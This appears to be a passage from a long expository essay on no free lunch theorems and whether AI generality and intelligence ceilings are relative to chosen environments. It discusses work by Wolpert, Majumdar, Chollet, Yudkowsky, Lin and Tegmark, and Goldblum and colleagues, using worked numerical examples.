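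*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) notes that free lunches "may or may not emerge" depending on how one generalises the theorem. The exception matters little in practice, because a digital computer works with finitely many points and values.

Learners still face limits on infinite problems. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, counts a method for predicting infinite bit sequences as successful if it eventually stops making mistakes. The bits up to its last mistake then determine the whole sequence, since the method predicts the rest correctly. There are only countably many finite beginnings, so every method succeeds on countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. This argument needs no weights, but it doesn't rank the methods.

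Self-play is an exception to the theorems even when everything is finite and all weights are equal. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), Wolpert and Macready studied algorithms that use practice games to choose a champion to face opponents. They proved that some of these algorithms are better than others on average over all possible games.

A small game shows how this can happen. An agent chooses between two moves, L and R, and its opponent has two possible replies to each. Each of the four combinations is a win or a loss for the agent, so there are sixteen possible games, all weighted equally. The agent can test two combinations before choosing its move, and it scores 1 only if that move wins against both replies.

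- Prober tests L against the first reply. If L wins, Prober tests it against the second reply, and commits to L if it wins again and to R if it loses. If L loses the first test, Prober tests R against the first reply and then commits to R.
- Spreader tests each move once, against the first reply, and commits to a move that won.

Prober succeeds in seven of the sixteen games and Spreader in six. The search theorem still holds for the test results, since each agent sees two wins in four games, two losses in four, and one of each in the other eight. But after two wins, Prober knows that L is safe, while Spreader still has an untested reply to each move. The theorem covers only scores that depend solely on the values seen, and this score also depends on which combinations the agent tested and on the results of those it didn't test.

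With two tests, an agent can succeed in at most seven of the sixteen cases, and with no tests it succeeds in four. So under uniform weights, agents can be ranked on this kind of task, and their performance has a meaningful ceiling. All agents are guaranteed to tie under the uniform average only if their scores meet the theorems' conditions.

### What the theorems leave out

The theorems ignore how much computation an algorithm uses to choose each point. Igel points out in *No Free Lunch Theorems* that it therefore makes no difference whether an algorithm goes through the points in order or runs a complex simulation before every step. When time is limited, however, a faster algorithm has an advantage even under the uniform average. In the earlier example with values from 1 to 100, an algorithm that is twice as fast can make forty evaluations instead of twenty, which raises its chance of finding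 a value in the best tenth from about 88% to 98.5%.

How much this matters depends on the problem. In most of the applications Igel has worked on, evaluating the function took far longer than choosing the next point. But Jansen gives an example that needs few evaluations and may still take an infeasible amount of computing time. The functions in his example take n bits and add up a constant, a weight for each bit that is 1, and a weight for each pair of bits that are both 1. An algorithm can work out every weight by testing the string of all 0s, each string with a single 1 and each string with two 1s. For 100 bits that takes 5,051 evaluations. The algorithm then has to compute which string is best, which it can confirm with one more evaluation. Computing the best string is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and trying every string would mean checking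 about 10³⁰ of them.

Memory makes a similar difference. Suppose one algorithm goes through a billion points in order, while another picks new points at random and keeps a list of those it has visited. The theorem ranks them equally, but after a million evaluations the first stores only its current position, which takes 30 bits, while the second stores a million such positions.

Without a list of the points it has visited, the second algorithm would sometimes return to old ones, and the two algorithms would no longer tie. If one of three points has the value 1, random search needs three looks on average to find it when it can repeat points and two when it can't. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that revisiting points breaks the permutation closure that the theorem needs.

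The learning theorems likewise leave out performance on training examples, where memory alone can give a learner an advantage, as it did with the labels of A and B.

### Uneven data

When some cases are much more common than others, many new cases repeat training examples, so performance on cases already seen becomes important. Suzuki and Wang's result for uneven distributions replaces the tie between learners with a statement about how much data a learner needs. Besides the lower bound described earlier, they prove an upper bound on the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a learner's error on its training examples and its expected error on new cases. With enough data relative to the effective number of cases, the gap is small however large the model is. The bound applies to any deterministic learner that ignores the order of its examples.

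The Rényi entropy behind the effective number has an adjustable setting called its order, α. For any α other than 1, the effective number is

(Σ Q(z)^α)^(1/(1−α)),

where Q(z) is the probability of case z. A low order gives rare cases more influence. Suppose that one case has probability 0.9 and a thousand others share the remaining 0.1 equally. The effective number is 1,001 at order 0, about 120 at order 1/2, and about 3 as the order approaches 1. The upper bound can use any order from 0 to 1, but at order 1 it doesn't shrink as the data grow, so the most favourable count is not available.

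This could also explain why a neural network that generalises well when trained on real labels fails to generalise when trained on random ones. If each label is chosen at random from ten possibilities, the effective number of cases becomes ten times as large, so the amount of data that guarantees a small gap grows at least tenfold.

A learner can have a small gap and still have a large error, because it can do equally badly on old and new cases. The bound also doesn't favour any learner, since it applies even to one that memorises its examples and gives a fixed answer everywhere else. If all labellings count equally, all learners still have the same average error on cases they have never seen, and an uneven distribution of cases only makes those unseen cases less frequent.

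## The case that rankings and ceilings are relative to the environments chosen

Exact ties between agents are rare, so under almost any unequal weighting of environments, some agents score higher than others. People who hold that intelligence is relative can accept this. They claim that neither a ranking nor a maximum has a definite meaning until someone specifies the probabilities of the environments in the inner product formula.

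To state the claim exactly, let μ be an environment distribution and let B be a budget of resources. An agent's *generality* is its expected score:

G(A; μ, B) = Σ_E μ(E) × (score of agent A in environment E within budget B).

In this notation the ceiling is

C(μ, B) = max_A G(A; μ, B),

and the headroom above agent A is C(μ, B) − G(A; μ, B).

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses this definition of generality but calls environments tasks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI system about as versatile as a person. He also defines an agent's regret on a task as how far it falls short of an oracle, the best possible agent for that task. The oracle can be a different agent for each task, while the ceiling is the best average a single agent can reach across all of them, so the oracle's average can be far higher. In the four-bit task, each sequence has some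 rule that predicts it correctly, so the oracle averages 1, but under uniform weights the ceiling is 1/2. Headroom measured from the oracle would therefore be large even for the best possible agent.

### One bit to predict

An agent sees one bit and predicts the next. The next bit repeats the first with probability w and flips with probability 1 − w, so w is the weight on a "repeat" environment and 1 − w the weight on a "flip" environment. An agent that predicts "same" with probability p scores

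pw + (1 − p)(1 − w),

which is equal to 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(w − 1/2). The second form shows that an agent beats chance only if it leans the same way as the world. The score changes in a straight line as p changes, so its highest value is at p = 0 or p = 1, and the ceiling is the larger of w and 1 − w.

In the table, Repeater and Switcher are the agents from the four-bit task, and Leaner predicts "same" 70% of the time.

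| w | Repeater (p = 1) | Leaner (p = 0.7) | Switcher (p = 0) | Ceiling | Headroom above Leaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

Three claims about a table like this are easy to confuse, though each can be true while another is false. They are that changing the weights changes the order of the agents, that it changes which agent is best, and that it changes the ceiling, and with it the headroom above any given agent.

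If w falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the ceiling falls by a third, but Repeater still ranks first and Switcher last. Leaner's gap to the ceiling shrinks to a quarter of its former size, even though its predictions are the same as before. If w falls from 0.9 to 0.1 instead, the ceiling is still 0.9, but the ranking reverses and Switcher becomes the best agent.

The order of the other agents can also change while the best agent stays the same. Suppose one student scores 0.9 on each of two exams, a second scores 0.7 and 0.3, and a third scores 0.3 and 0.7. The first student is best under any weights, but the other two swap places when the weight on the first exam passes one half. The theorems rule out a dominant agent like the first student over the full set of problems, but not over a smaller set.

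If people beat an AI system on some tasks and lose to it on others, which of them ranks higher overall depends on how much weight each task gets. These results don't show how far, if at all, the ceiling on intelligence is above human level.

The ranking reverses only at w = 0.5, because the gap between an agent with probability p and one with probability q is (p − q)(2w − 1). Two people who disagree about whether w is 0.6 or 0.9 therefore agree on the whole ranking. They disagree about Leaner's headroom, which is 0.3(2w − 1) for w above one half and so can be anything from 0 to 0.3.

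Mixing environments tends to lower the ceiling. In an equal mixture of two distributions, every agent's generality is the average of its scores on the two, so the mixture's ceiling can't exceed the average of the two original ceilings. It falls below that average whenever no single agent is best for both. An equal mixture of the w = 0.9 world and the w = 0.1 world is the w = 0.5 world, where the ceiling is 0.5. Leaner has headroom of 0.24 in one world, 0.56 in the other and none in the mixture. A broader test can therefore leave less headroom than either of the narrow tests it combines, at least for agents that can't tell which world they are in.

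### An agent that finds out which world it is in

The obvious reply is that a general agent would watch for a while before choosing "same" or "different."

Suppose w is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability, and stays fixed. Before its prediction counts, the agent sees some practice rounds, in each of which a bit either repeats or flips. An agent called Copier predicts whatever happened most often in practice. After one practice round, it is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After three, the majority matches the more likely outcome with probability 0.972, and Copier is right with probability about 0.88. Repeater and Switcher still average 0.5.

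Copier also reaches the ceiling at both of these budgets. With no practice the ceiling is 0.5, with one round it is 0.82, with three it is about 0.88, and with unlimited practice it approaches 0.9. The weights are the same in all four cases, so the ceilings differ only because of the budget.

This is a good reply, because Copier does well without being told which world it is in. But the reply holds only if the world's rule stays the same between practice and test. If the rule reverses, Copier scores 0.18 after one round, and an agent that predicts the opposite of what it saw scores 0.82. If staying and reversing are equally likely, both agents score 0.5.

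Wolpert's version of this point applies to any track record. Professors Smith and Jones each choose a search algorithm for every problem they are given, and Smith's choices have usually done better. One forecaster predicts that Smith will stay ahead, and another predicts that Jones will now do better. Like Wolpert's two scientists, the forecasters do equally well over all possible worlds, even if Jones has always chosen random search. Test results are also a track record. They rank agents on the problems in the test, and extending that ranking to new problems requires an assumption about how the new problems relate to the old ones.

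Almost anyone would bet on Smith, so almost everyone already gives more weight to worlds in which the past is a guide to the future. The relativist is therefore right that Copier's advantage depends on weights. But the assumption that rules persist is much weaker than an assumption about what the rules are, and people can share it while having no opinion about w. This narrows the disagreement about weights but doesn't end it.

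### Choices besides the weights

Each task in Majumdar's framework has two parts, a process that generates observations in response to the agent's actions and a function that scores the resulting history. Complete knowledge of physics would cover only the process. In a world where the second bit always repeats the first, one task could reward correct predictions and another could reward wrong ones. Repeater scores 1 on the first task and 0 on the second, although the world is the same in both. To weight the two tasks, someone has to decide how much each goal matters.

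This argument is weaker against an agent that can take instructions. If the agent knows which goal applies, it can predict the next bit and then give the correct or the wrong answer as required. The value of each kind of knowledge still depends on the goal, since an agent with limited resources can't learn everything and some goals require knowledge that others don't.

Rankings can also depend on how scores are summarised. Besides the average, Majumdar defines a tail measure, the highest score that an agent reaches on all but a fraction δ of tasks. Suppose one agent scores 1 on 80% of tasks and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0.7 on every task. The first agent has the higher average, 0.8 compared with 0.7. With δ = 0.1, however, the first agent's tail score is 0, because it fails on more than a tenth of the tasks, and the second agent's is 0.7. The ranking reverses even though the task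 weights are the same.

According to Majumdar, a "human-level" standard doesn't avoid these choices. People differ in culture, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks or budget for measuring them. They fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines. They understand the unstated meanings of everyday speech, he argues, because they grew up among the regularities that make this easy. The budget matters as much as the tasks. A person with a calculator has different headroom on the same exam from a person without one, and it isn't obvious which of them AI should be compared with.

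### How much of Majumdar's result is theorem

Majumdar defines artificial general intelligence relative to a family of tasks T, a distribution μ over them, a performance measure Π and a budget B, and writes AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B) when agent A has it. To qualify, an agent must satisfy nine axioms. The breadth axiom requires it to reach a threshold score on all but a fraction δ of tasks drawn from μ. The others concern learning within a task, transfer from old tasks to new ones, combinations of tasks, robustness to changes in a task, pursuit of high-level goals, use of tools, well-calibrated confidence and respect for constraints.

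He then proves that no version of the statement holds independently of the distribution. The proof takes an agent that does better on one task than on another, puts all the weight on each task in turn, and sets the thresholds between the two scores, so the agent passes under one distribution and fails under the other.

Most of this follows from defining the property by weighted averages, which change with the weights unless all the things averaged are equal. The proof adds only that agents do better on some tasks than on others, which nobody disputes. The proof is also loose about the other axioms, because a high score on one task doesn't show that the agent benefits from transfer or has well-calibrated confidence.

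A related proposition makes a stronger claim, which its proof doesn't support. It states that whenever more than one distribution is admissible, no distribution-free test can match the verdicts under all of them. Majumdar argues that because the agent's average differs between two of the distributions, the verdict must differ too. But an agent that averages 0.9 under one and 0.8 under the other passes a threshold of 0.7 under both.

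Another of his theorems shows that an agent's lowest average score, across all distributions over a finite family of tasks, equals its score on its worst single task, because a distribution can put all its weight there. This rules out very little by itself. An agent that scores at least 0.8 on every task has a generality of at least 0.8 under every distribution. If anything rules out such an agent, it is the no free lunch argument. In the repeat-or-flip task, the worse of an agent's two scores is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is never above one half.

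So the definition makes rankings and ceilings relative to the environments chosen, and the older theorems are evidence that this matters. Without those theorems, one agent could be excellent at everything, and then the choice of weights would make no practical difference.

#### Cliff sets

Majumdar claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can take the property away. He calls a set of tasks a *cliff set* if the agent falls below the threshold on all of them and a small shift of the distribution can reach them. His construction needs only one failed task anywhere in the family, and despite the name, that task need not be near tasks the agent does well. The construction moves a share η of the weight onto the failed task, so the agent then fails with probability at least η.

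The breadth axiom, however, tolerates failure on a fraction δ of tasks, and the proof works only if η is larger than δ. Suppose δ is 5% and the agent currently fails on 1% of tasks. Moving 3% of the weight to tasks it fails raises its failure rate to about 4%, which the axiom allows, while moving 6% raises it to about 7%, which is too high. Majumdar measures shifts by *total variation distance*, the largest change in the probability of any set of tasks, so no shift smaller than four percentage points can make this agent violate the axiom. An arbitrarily small shift is enough only if the agent is already at the limit or the axiom tolerates no failures.

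His theorem that universal robustness is impossible has the same gap. The proof treats any harm from a perturbation, on any positive share of tasks, as a violation, which is correct only when the tolerated share is zero.

The calibration axiom is easier to break, although Majumdar's proof doesn't use it. It requires an agent's confidence to match its success rate at every level of confidence, even those it rarely reports. Suppose an agent reports 97% confidence on only one task, which it fails, and that task previously had no weight. Giving the task any weight, however small, breaks the axiom, though an agent would have to be oddly built for this to happen.

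Total variation distance also ignores how similar tasks are. Moving 1% of the weight from a question to a rephrased version of it counts as the same distance as moving it to an unrelated problem in another field. Majumdar mentions Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far the weight has to move, but he proves nothing with it. Someone judging how fragile an agent is in practice needs to know whether it fails on tasks similar to those it does well, and his theorem doesn't establish that.

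#### What a fixed distribution allows

One of his results helps people who want to measure generality. If an agent practises on n tasks drawn from μ, the average gap between its score on those tasks and its generality under μ is at most √(2I/n). Here I is the *mutual information* between the practice tasks and the resulting agent, which is roughly how much the agent retains about which tasks it got. With a thousand tasks and I equal to 5 (in natural-log units), the average gap is at most 0.1.

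Majumdar concludes that practice results are poor evidence of general ability when I is small. The formula implies the opposite, because a smaller I means a smaller gap. So once someone has fixed the distribution, people can estimate generality under it from samples. The relativist is right that the estimate doesn't carry over to another distribution, but it isn't vague.

Majumdar concludes that strong claims of AGI without a stated distribution are "not false but undefined", and that predictions of when AGI will arrive therefore lack formal meaning. This follows if one accepts his definition. But someone who forecasts when a system will be able to do a listed set of jobs at a stated cost has already specified the tasks and the budget, and only needs to add weights for the tasks. Majumdar's terms also allow a definite claim about a limited class of distributions without choosing one, such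 as "Repeater beats Switcher for every w above one half".

### Efficiency over a scope of tasks

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC puzzles, also arrived at a relative definition, but by asking what a test of intelligence should reward. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the tasks. According to ARC Prize, which runs a competition based on his puzzles, measuring skill alone is not enough because developers can raise it with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, which hides how well the system generalises.

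In the repeat-or-flip world with w at 0.9, Repeater scores 0.9 without any practice, because its builder put the answer in. Copier starts with no preference and scores 0.82 after one practice round. Repeater has more skill, but Copier has the better claim to intelligence on Chollet's definition, since it turned one observation into a gain of 0.32 over chance and would have gained as much if w had been 0.1.

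The definition corrects for an advantage that a plain average rewards, but it still requires choosing a scope of tasks, and a different scope can change which system learns most efficiently. In worlds that reverse their rule after practice, for example, experience makes Copier do worse. Chollet also applies this to people, regarding human intelligence as general only within a limited range of tasks. This fits the view in his 2017 essay that no intelligence is general without qualification.

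ARC Prize, following him, defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. This definition is precise enough to test once someone has chosen the puzzles. Meeting it would show that a system learns those puzzles as efficiently as people do, but not how far above people the ceiling is.

The ceiling also depends on whether intelligence is efficiency or capacity. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, one speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity and not a process. The other doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though he finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Suppose two systems have the same learning rule, but one gets three practice rounds and the other gets one. They are equally efficient in the sense that each learns as much as possible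 from what it has seen, but the first scores 0.88 and the second 0.82. Both are at the maximum if intelligence is efficiency, but the second has room to improve if intelligence is the capacity to get things right.

In a later post, quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet draws a conclusion about limits from the efficiency view. He calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where further improvement eventually becomes marginal. Towell agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height but thinks the post is mostly wrong.

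The repeat-or-flip world has a bound of this kind. After one practice round, no agent can have an expected score above 0.82, and Copier reaches that score. The figure of 0.82 depends on the assumption that w is 0.9 or 0.1. If w were 0.99 or 0.01, the bound after one round would be 0.98, and if all values of w between 0 and 1 were equally likely, it would be two thirds. Copier reaches the bound in all of these cases. A person or an AI system might be close to the bound over one scope and far from it over another, so a claim that either is close to the bound needs to specify a scope and be supported by a measurement.

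## The reply that the real world is structured

Two years before Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency over a scope of tasks, he made a stronger claim in his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017). He wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence" and that "we know this for a fact" from the no free lunch theorem, because no algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems. He was arguing against the idea that an AI system slightly better than people at solving problems would design a better system, which would design a better one again, until AI far surpassed human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, responds to the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

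From there Chollet argues that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. Go programs specialise in Go, octopuses in being octopuses and humans in being human, and he doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He concludes that nobody can make an agent arbitrarily intelligent by improving its brain alone. The theorem is relevant only to the first step of this argument. The later steps depend on observations about animals, people and institutions, whose truth does not depend on the theorem.

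The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Quickies*, a blog post from late 2017, called the theorem the "trivial" statement that nothing outperforms brute-force search on random instances of a problem. He wrote that citing it to establish anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". He found some valuable criticisms in the essay but thought it came nowhere near the standard computer scientists expect of an impossibility proof.

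Another computer scientist, Boaz Barak, read the essay because of Aaronson's post and liked it more than he had expected to. He agreed that intelligence alone rarely explains why some people greatly influenced history. But he rejected the title and disputed Chollet's claim that science progresses linearly. Barak thinks it accelerates, because scientists use each advance to make further ones. He doesn't discuss the theorem.

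### A ladder of predictors

Aaronson's remark assumes that real problems are not random instances. Yudkowsky gives the argument behind that assumption, using sequences of coin flips.

Almost all sequences of coin flips have no pattern. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 flips but fewer than 2⁹¹ descriptions of 90 bits or less, so no language can describe even one sequence in 500 that briefly. After a thousand heads in a row, an agent that considered all sequences equally likely would still assign a probability of one half to heads on the next flip.

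In the actual world, a million heads in a row make another head more likely. Yudkowsky argues that in such a world predictors have a rough order, from narrow to general:

1. A fixed rule gives heads a probability of 0.73 on every flip. No predictor does better on a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but the rule can't adjust to any other coin.
2. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every frequency of heads as equally likely. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next head a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). That is 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails.
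3. A human can also notice order. In HTTHTTHTT, Laplace's rule only learns that about a third of the flips are heads, while a person soon predicts each flip with near certainty.
4. Solomonoff induction, which weights every program that could have produced the data by how short it is, can learn any regularity that a short program generates. No physical computer can run it.

Each predictor does well in a broader range of worlds than the one before it. This isn't dominance, since the fixed rule still beats Laplace's rule on the coin it was designed for.

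### What generality costs

The penalty for moving up the ladder is small and can be calculated. If a predictor, before seeing any flips, gives a probability of 1/2ᵇ to the sequence that then comes up, it needs b bits for that sequence, and fewer bits are better. Blind guessing gives each flip a probability of one half, so it always needs 100 bits for 100 flips.

For Laplace's rule, the probability of a sequence is the product of its predictions along the way. For HHT the predictions are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/12. For HTH they are 1/2, 1/3 and 2/4, which also multiply to 1/12. In general the denominators run from 2 to n + 1, while the numerators count up from 1 separately for heads and for tails. A sequence of n flips with h heads therefore has probability

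h! (n − h)! / (n + 1)! = 1 / ((n + 1) × (n choose h)),

where "n choose h" is the number of sequences with h heads. In effect the rule divides its belief equally among the n + 1 possible numbers of heads, and then equally among the sequences with each number. For 100 flips, the first division costs log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. The second costs about 96.3 bits if there are 50 heads and 80.7 if there are 73, which makes totals of about 103 and 87.

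The table compares these predictors in bits. A human has no formula, so a simple agent called Spotter takes the human's place as the third predictor on the ladder. Spotter gives half of its initial belief to Laplace's rule and half to the possibility that a block of one to eight flips repeats forever. Within the second half, all eight lengths are equally likely, as are all blocks of the same length.

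| 100 flips | Blind guessing | Fixed 0.73 | Laplace's rule | Spotter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 heads, no repeating block | 100 | 117 | 103 | 104 |
| 73 heads, no repeating block | 100 | 84 | 87 | 88 |
| 7 heads, no repeating block | 100 | 179 | 41 | 42 |
| HTT repeated | 100 | 140 | 96 | 7 |

Laplace's rule loses 3 bits to blind guessing on the first sequence and gains 13 on the second. Three bits is also the most it can lose in 100 flips, because more sequences have 50 heads than any other number. In a thousand flips its largest possible loss is still under 5 bits, while its gain on a sequence with 73% heads grows to about 154. On its own coin, the fixed rule beats Laplace's rule by only 3 bits in 100 flips. Yudkowsky comments that knowing the coin's bias in advance helps little unless the first few flips matter a great deal.

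Spotter needs at most one bit more than Laplace's rule, because half of its belief follows that rule. By the same reasoning, an agent that divides its belief equally among 1,024 specialist predictors needs at most ten bits more than the best of them, on any sequence of any length.

None of this contradicts the theorems. Laplace's rule beats blind guessing on only about 3.5% of the possible sequences, those with at most 39 heads or at least 61. It loses on all the others, and its average over all sequences is about 102.3 bits. With this scoring, blind guessing does strictly best on the uniform average, rather than tying with other predictors, because a predictor's probabilities must add up to 1 and any uneven division raises the average number of bits. Yudkowsky concedes that generality may not be a free lunch but says it is "not all that expensive".

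The mixture of 1,024 specialists also has to run all of them, which takes about a thousand times as much computing as running one. A forum post called *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* argues that comparisons between general and specialised algorithms need a stated budget, and that someone with a larger budget can combine the specialists into one system. A commenter gives the example of a chess program with a stored table of opening moves, which beats a general game-player that uses the same computing power. The general program could catch up by learning the rules and working out such a table in advance, but it couldn't store tables for every possible game. So with limited memory, specialists can keep an advantage even in a highly patterned world.

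### What remained of Chollet's claim

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, accepts an important part of the reply. He says that the theorem's "every possible problem" refers to a uniform distribution, and that practically relevant tasks in our universe don't follow one because the laws of physics make the universe a specialised environment. He still regards human intelligence as specialised, but now supports this with evidence about people.

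One of his examples is the travelling salesman problem. When the map has few cities, people find nearly the shortest route, and the time they take grows only in proportion to the number of cities. When researchers ask for the longest route, people do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited city next. The maps have as much structure as before, but it no longer suits people's perceptual strategies. People are also bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers, which takes more working memory than they have, and at puzzles in four or more dimensions.

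Yudkowsky and Chollet largely agree about how far human abilities reach. Yudkowsky notes that people can work on the Moon, though evolution never prepared them for it, because the Moon is enough like the Earth for past experience to be useful. He says a human would stop functioning in a universe where each measurement of an electron's charge was unrelated to earlier ones. Chollet observes that bodies shaped by the East African savanna can climb Everest but would die in nearly all of the universe by volume, and he thinks the mind is similarly limited. Human abilities look general when measured against the savanna and narrow when measured against the universe. The relativist is right that this depends on the choice of environments, but the theorem doesn't settle which choice to make.

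Yudkowsky also answers the octopus example with the coin rules. The part of the brain that controls movement might resemble the fixed 0.73 rule, in which case it could never learn to control a different body. Or it might resemble Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails. That rule also starts at 0.73, since (72 + 1)/(98 + 2) = 0.73, but its prediction changes with new flips. After a thousand flips of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, it would predict heads with about 13% probability. Built-in knowledge of this second kind slows learning in an unfamiliar world without preventing it. Yudkowsky says that which kind the brain has is an empirical question.

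### Why physics might produce structure

The coin argument assumes that the world has patterns. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, offer a physical explanation. They ask how neural networks with only thousands or millions of adjustable numbers can classify photographs well. A greyscale image with a million pixels, each taking one of 256 values, is one of 256^1,000,000 possible images. An arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would have to list a probability for each of them, which is far more numbers than there are atoms in the universe.

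Their answer is that physical processes produce only a tiny fraction of the imaginable data sets. They look at the probability of an image given what it shows, and take the negative logarithm of this probability. Physicists call the corresponding quantity in their own field the Hamiltonian, and it often has a simple form. A toy model of a million-pixel image shows how much three kinds of simplicity save:

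- *Low order* means that variables interact only a few at a time. If no term in the function involves more than two pixels, about 500 billion coefficients determine it completely.
- *Locality* means that things directly affect only their surroundings. If each pixel also interacts only with its four neighbours, about 4 million coefficients are enough.
- *Symmetry* means, in this case, that the same rules apply everywhere. If the coefficients don't depend on the position in the image, five remain.

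Five numbers can't describe photographs of cats, but the count shows how quickly such constraints shrink the set of possibilities. Common network designs build in matching constraints. Sparse connections suit local interactions, and convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position, suit symmetry. Lin and colleagues also prove that four neurons can multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy, so a small network can compute a polynomial with few terms.

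They also argue that many natural processes build their results in stages, and that networks with many layers suit such processes. Multiplying 32 numbers in a network with a single hidden layer takes at least 2³² neurons, or about 4.3 billion. A deeper network can multiply the numbers in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 31 multiplications at four neurons each, or 124 neurons.

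These results concern what a network of a given size can represent, which doesn't guarantee that it will predict new cases correctly after training. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, address that second question for image classification, and they look for the answer in the data. Standard learning theory allows the data to follow any distribution, including ones that make learning hopeless, while actual images have specific regularities:

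- Brightness changes slowly within an object and sharply at its edges.
- Images have similar statistics at different resolutions. In photographs of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park, Ruderman and Bialek found that the amount of contrast at spatial frequency k follows A/k^(2−η), where A and η are constants. A law of this form has no preferred scale.
- Few images lie near the boundary between two categories, such as cats and dogs.

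Training tends to steer networks towards smooth functions. Batterman and Woodward point out that this preference helps the networks do well on new images because images are mostly smooth too, so the preference doesn't explain their success by itself. They also report that learning can fail when the data lack these regularities.

### Why non-uniformity is not enough

The evidence about images concerns a match between particular agents and a particular kind of structure. Wolpert objects to replies that leave out this match. He agrees that real problems need not follow a uniform distribution, but denies that this alone establishes "anything whatsoever about what search algorithm to use".

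The repeat-or-flip worlds with w at 0.9 and at 0.1 are equally patterned but favour opposite agents. Search algorithms tie in Wolpert's average over all possible distributions. Some patterned worlds also favour no search algorithm. Suppose Laplace's rule gives the exact probabilities of coin sequences. A predictor can then predict much better by using earlier flips. But sequences with the same number of heads all have the same probability, which is Igel and Toussaint's condition for a tie between search algorithms. Someone who turns over hidden coins to find a head therefore gains nothing by choosing one order over another.

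Yudkowsky's term for the real world, "low-entropy", is therefore too broad for the conclusion he draws. A world that always produced the same irregular sequence of 100 flips would have no entropy, since nothing about it would be uncertain, but Laplace's rule would still do no better than blind guessing if about half of the flips were heads. Yudkowsky mentions a universe that avoids simple sequences, in which Solomonoff induction would do slightly worse than blind guessing. His argument requires a world in which the future is related to the past in a way that can be described compactly, and he says so elsewhere in the reply.

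Shorter versions of the reply omit this condition. A commenter on the forum post claims that "any" structure is enough to justify Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, but a universe where simple sequences tend not to occur also has structure, and that preference does badly there. The introductory AI safety website AISafety.info says that no free lunch holds only on the whole set of theoretically possible sequences, but exact ties also occur on much smaller sets and under very uneven weights.

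So the reply has to add that existing agents exploit the kind of structure the world has. Lin and colleagues make a claim of this kind when they say that the data sets people care about and the ones neural networks handle well are two tiny and remarkably similar subsets of all possible data sets. In the inner product formula, this would mean that the two arrows point in nearly the same direction. Unlike non-uniformity alone, that would be a reason to expect some agents to do better than others.

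Wolpert's remarks suggest that most scientists already believe something similar. They choose between methods by checking predictions against held-back data, which works only if real problems are suitably distributed. He says researchers argue about many other assumptions, such as that the world is smooth or simple, but nobody debates this one, although it is very hard to express mathematically. The reply still needs a premise about the world, but that premise is less controversial than the theorems make it seem.

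The physical explanation only partly supports the premise. Simple, local laws also allow people to build computers that run cryptographic generators, which turn a short key into a long string of bits. The key and the program together are a very short description of a million such bits, yet nobody knows a practical way to predict the next bit better than chance without the key. How much of the world's structure an agent can use therefore depends on its computing power as well as on physics.

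Agents may also match the data partly because of how people selected it. Lin and colleagues' claim concerns natural images, sounds, drawings and text, which people collected because they could make sense of them. Chollet makes the same criticism of intelligence tests, which contain only tasks that people can recognise and perform. Success on such material shows that agents can exploit the structure that people notice, but it is weaker evidence of how they would perform on problems that no human would have thought to include.

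## Evidence that real problems and neural networks share a bias to simplicity

Lin and colleagues claim that neural networks do well on the same tiny subset of data sets that people care about. This is hard to test without a measure that applies to both networks and data sets. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) use the length of computer programs as that measure. They argue that real problems tend to be simple by this measure and that networks are biased toward simple answers, which would explain why one kind of model does well on so many problems.

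### Kolmogorov complexity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x in a fixed programming language. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. The exact value of K(x) depends on the language.

Almost all long strings have no description much shorter than themselves. The earlier count of coin sequences works for any length n. Fewer than 2^(n−k+1) of the 2ⁿ strings can have a program of n − k bits or less, so the chance that a uniformly random string has a complexity of n − k or less is at most 2^(1−k). This bound doesn't depend on n, so the chance that a string can be shortened by 100 bits or more is less than one in 10²⁹, whether it has a thousand bits or a trillion.

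No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of every string x, but the size of any compressed version of x plus the size of the program that unpacks it gives an upper limit. People can therefore prove that data are simple, but not that a long string is complex.

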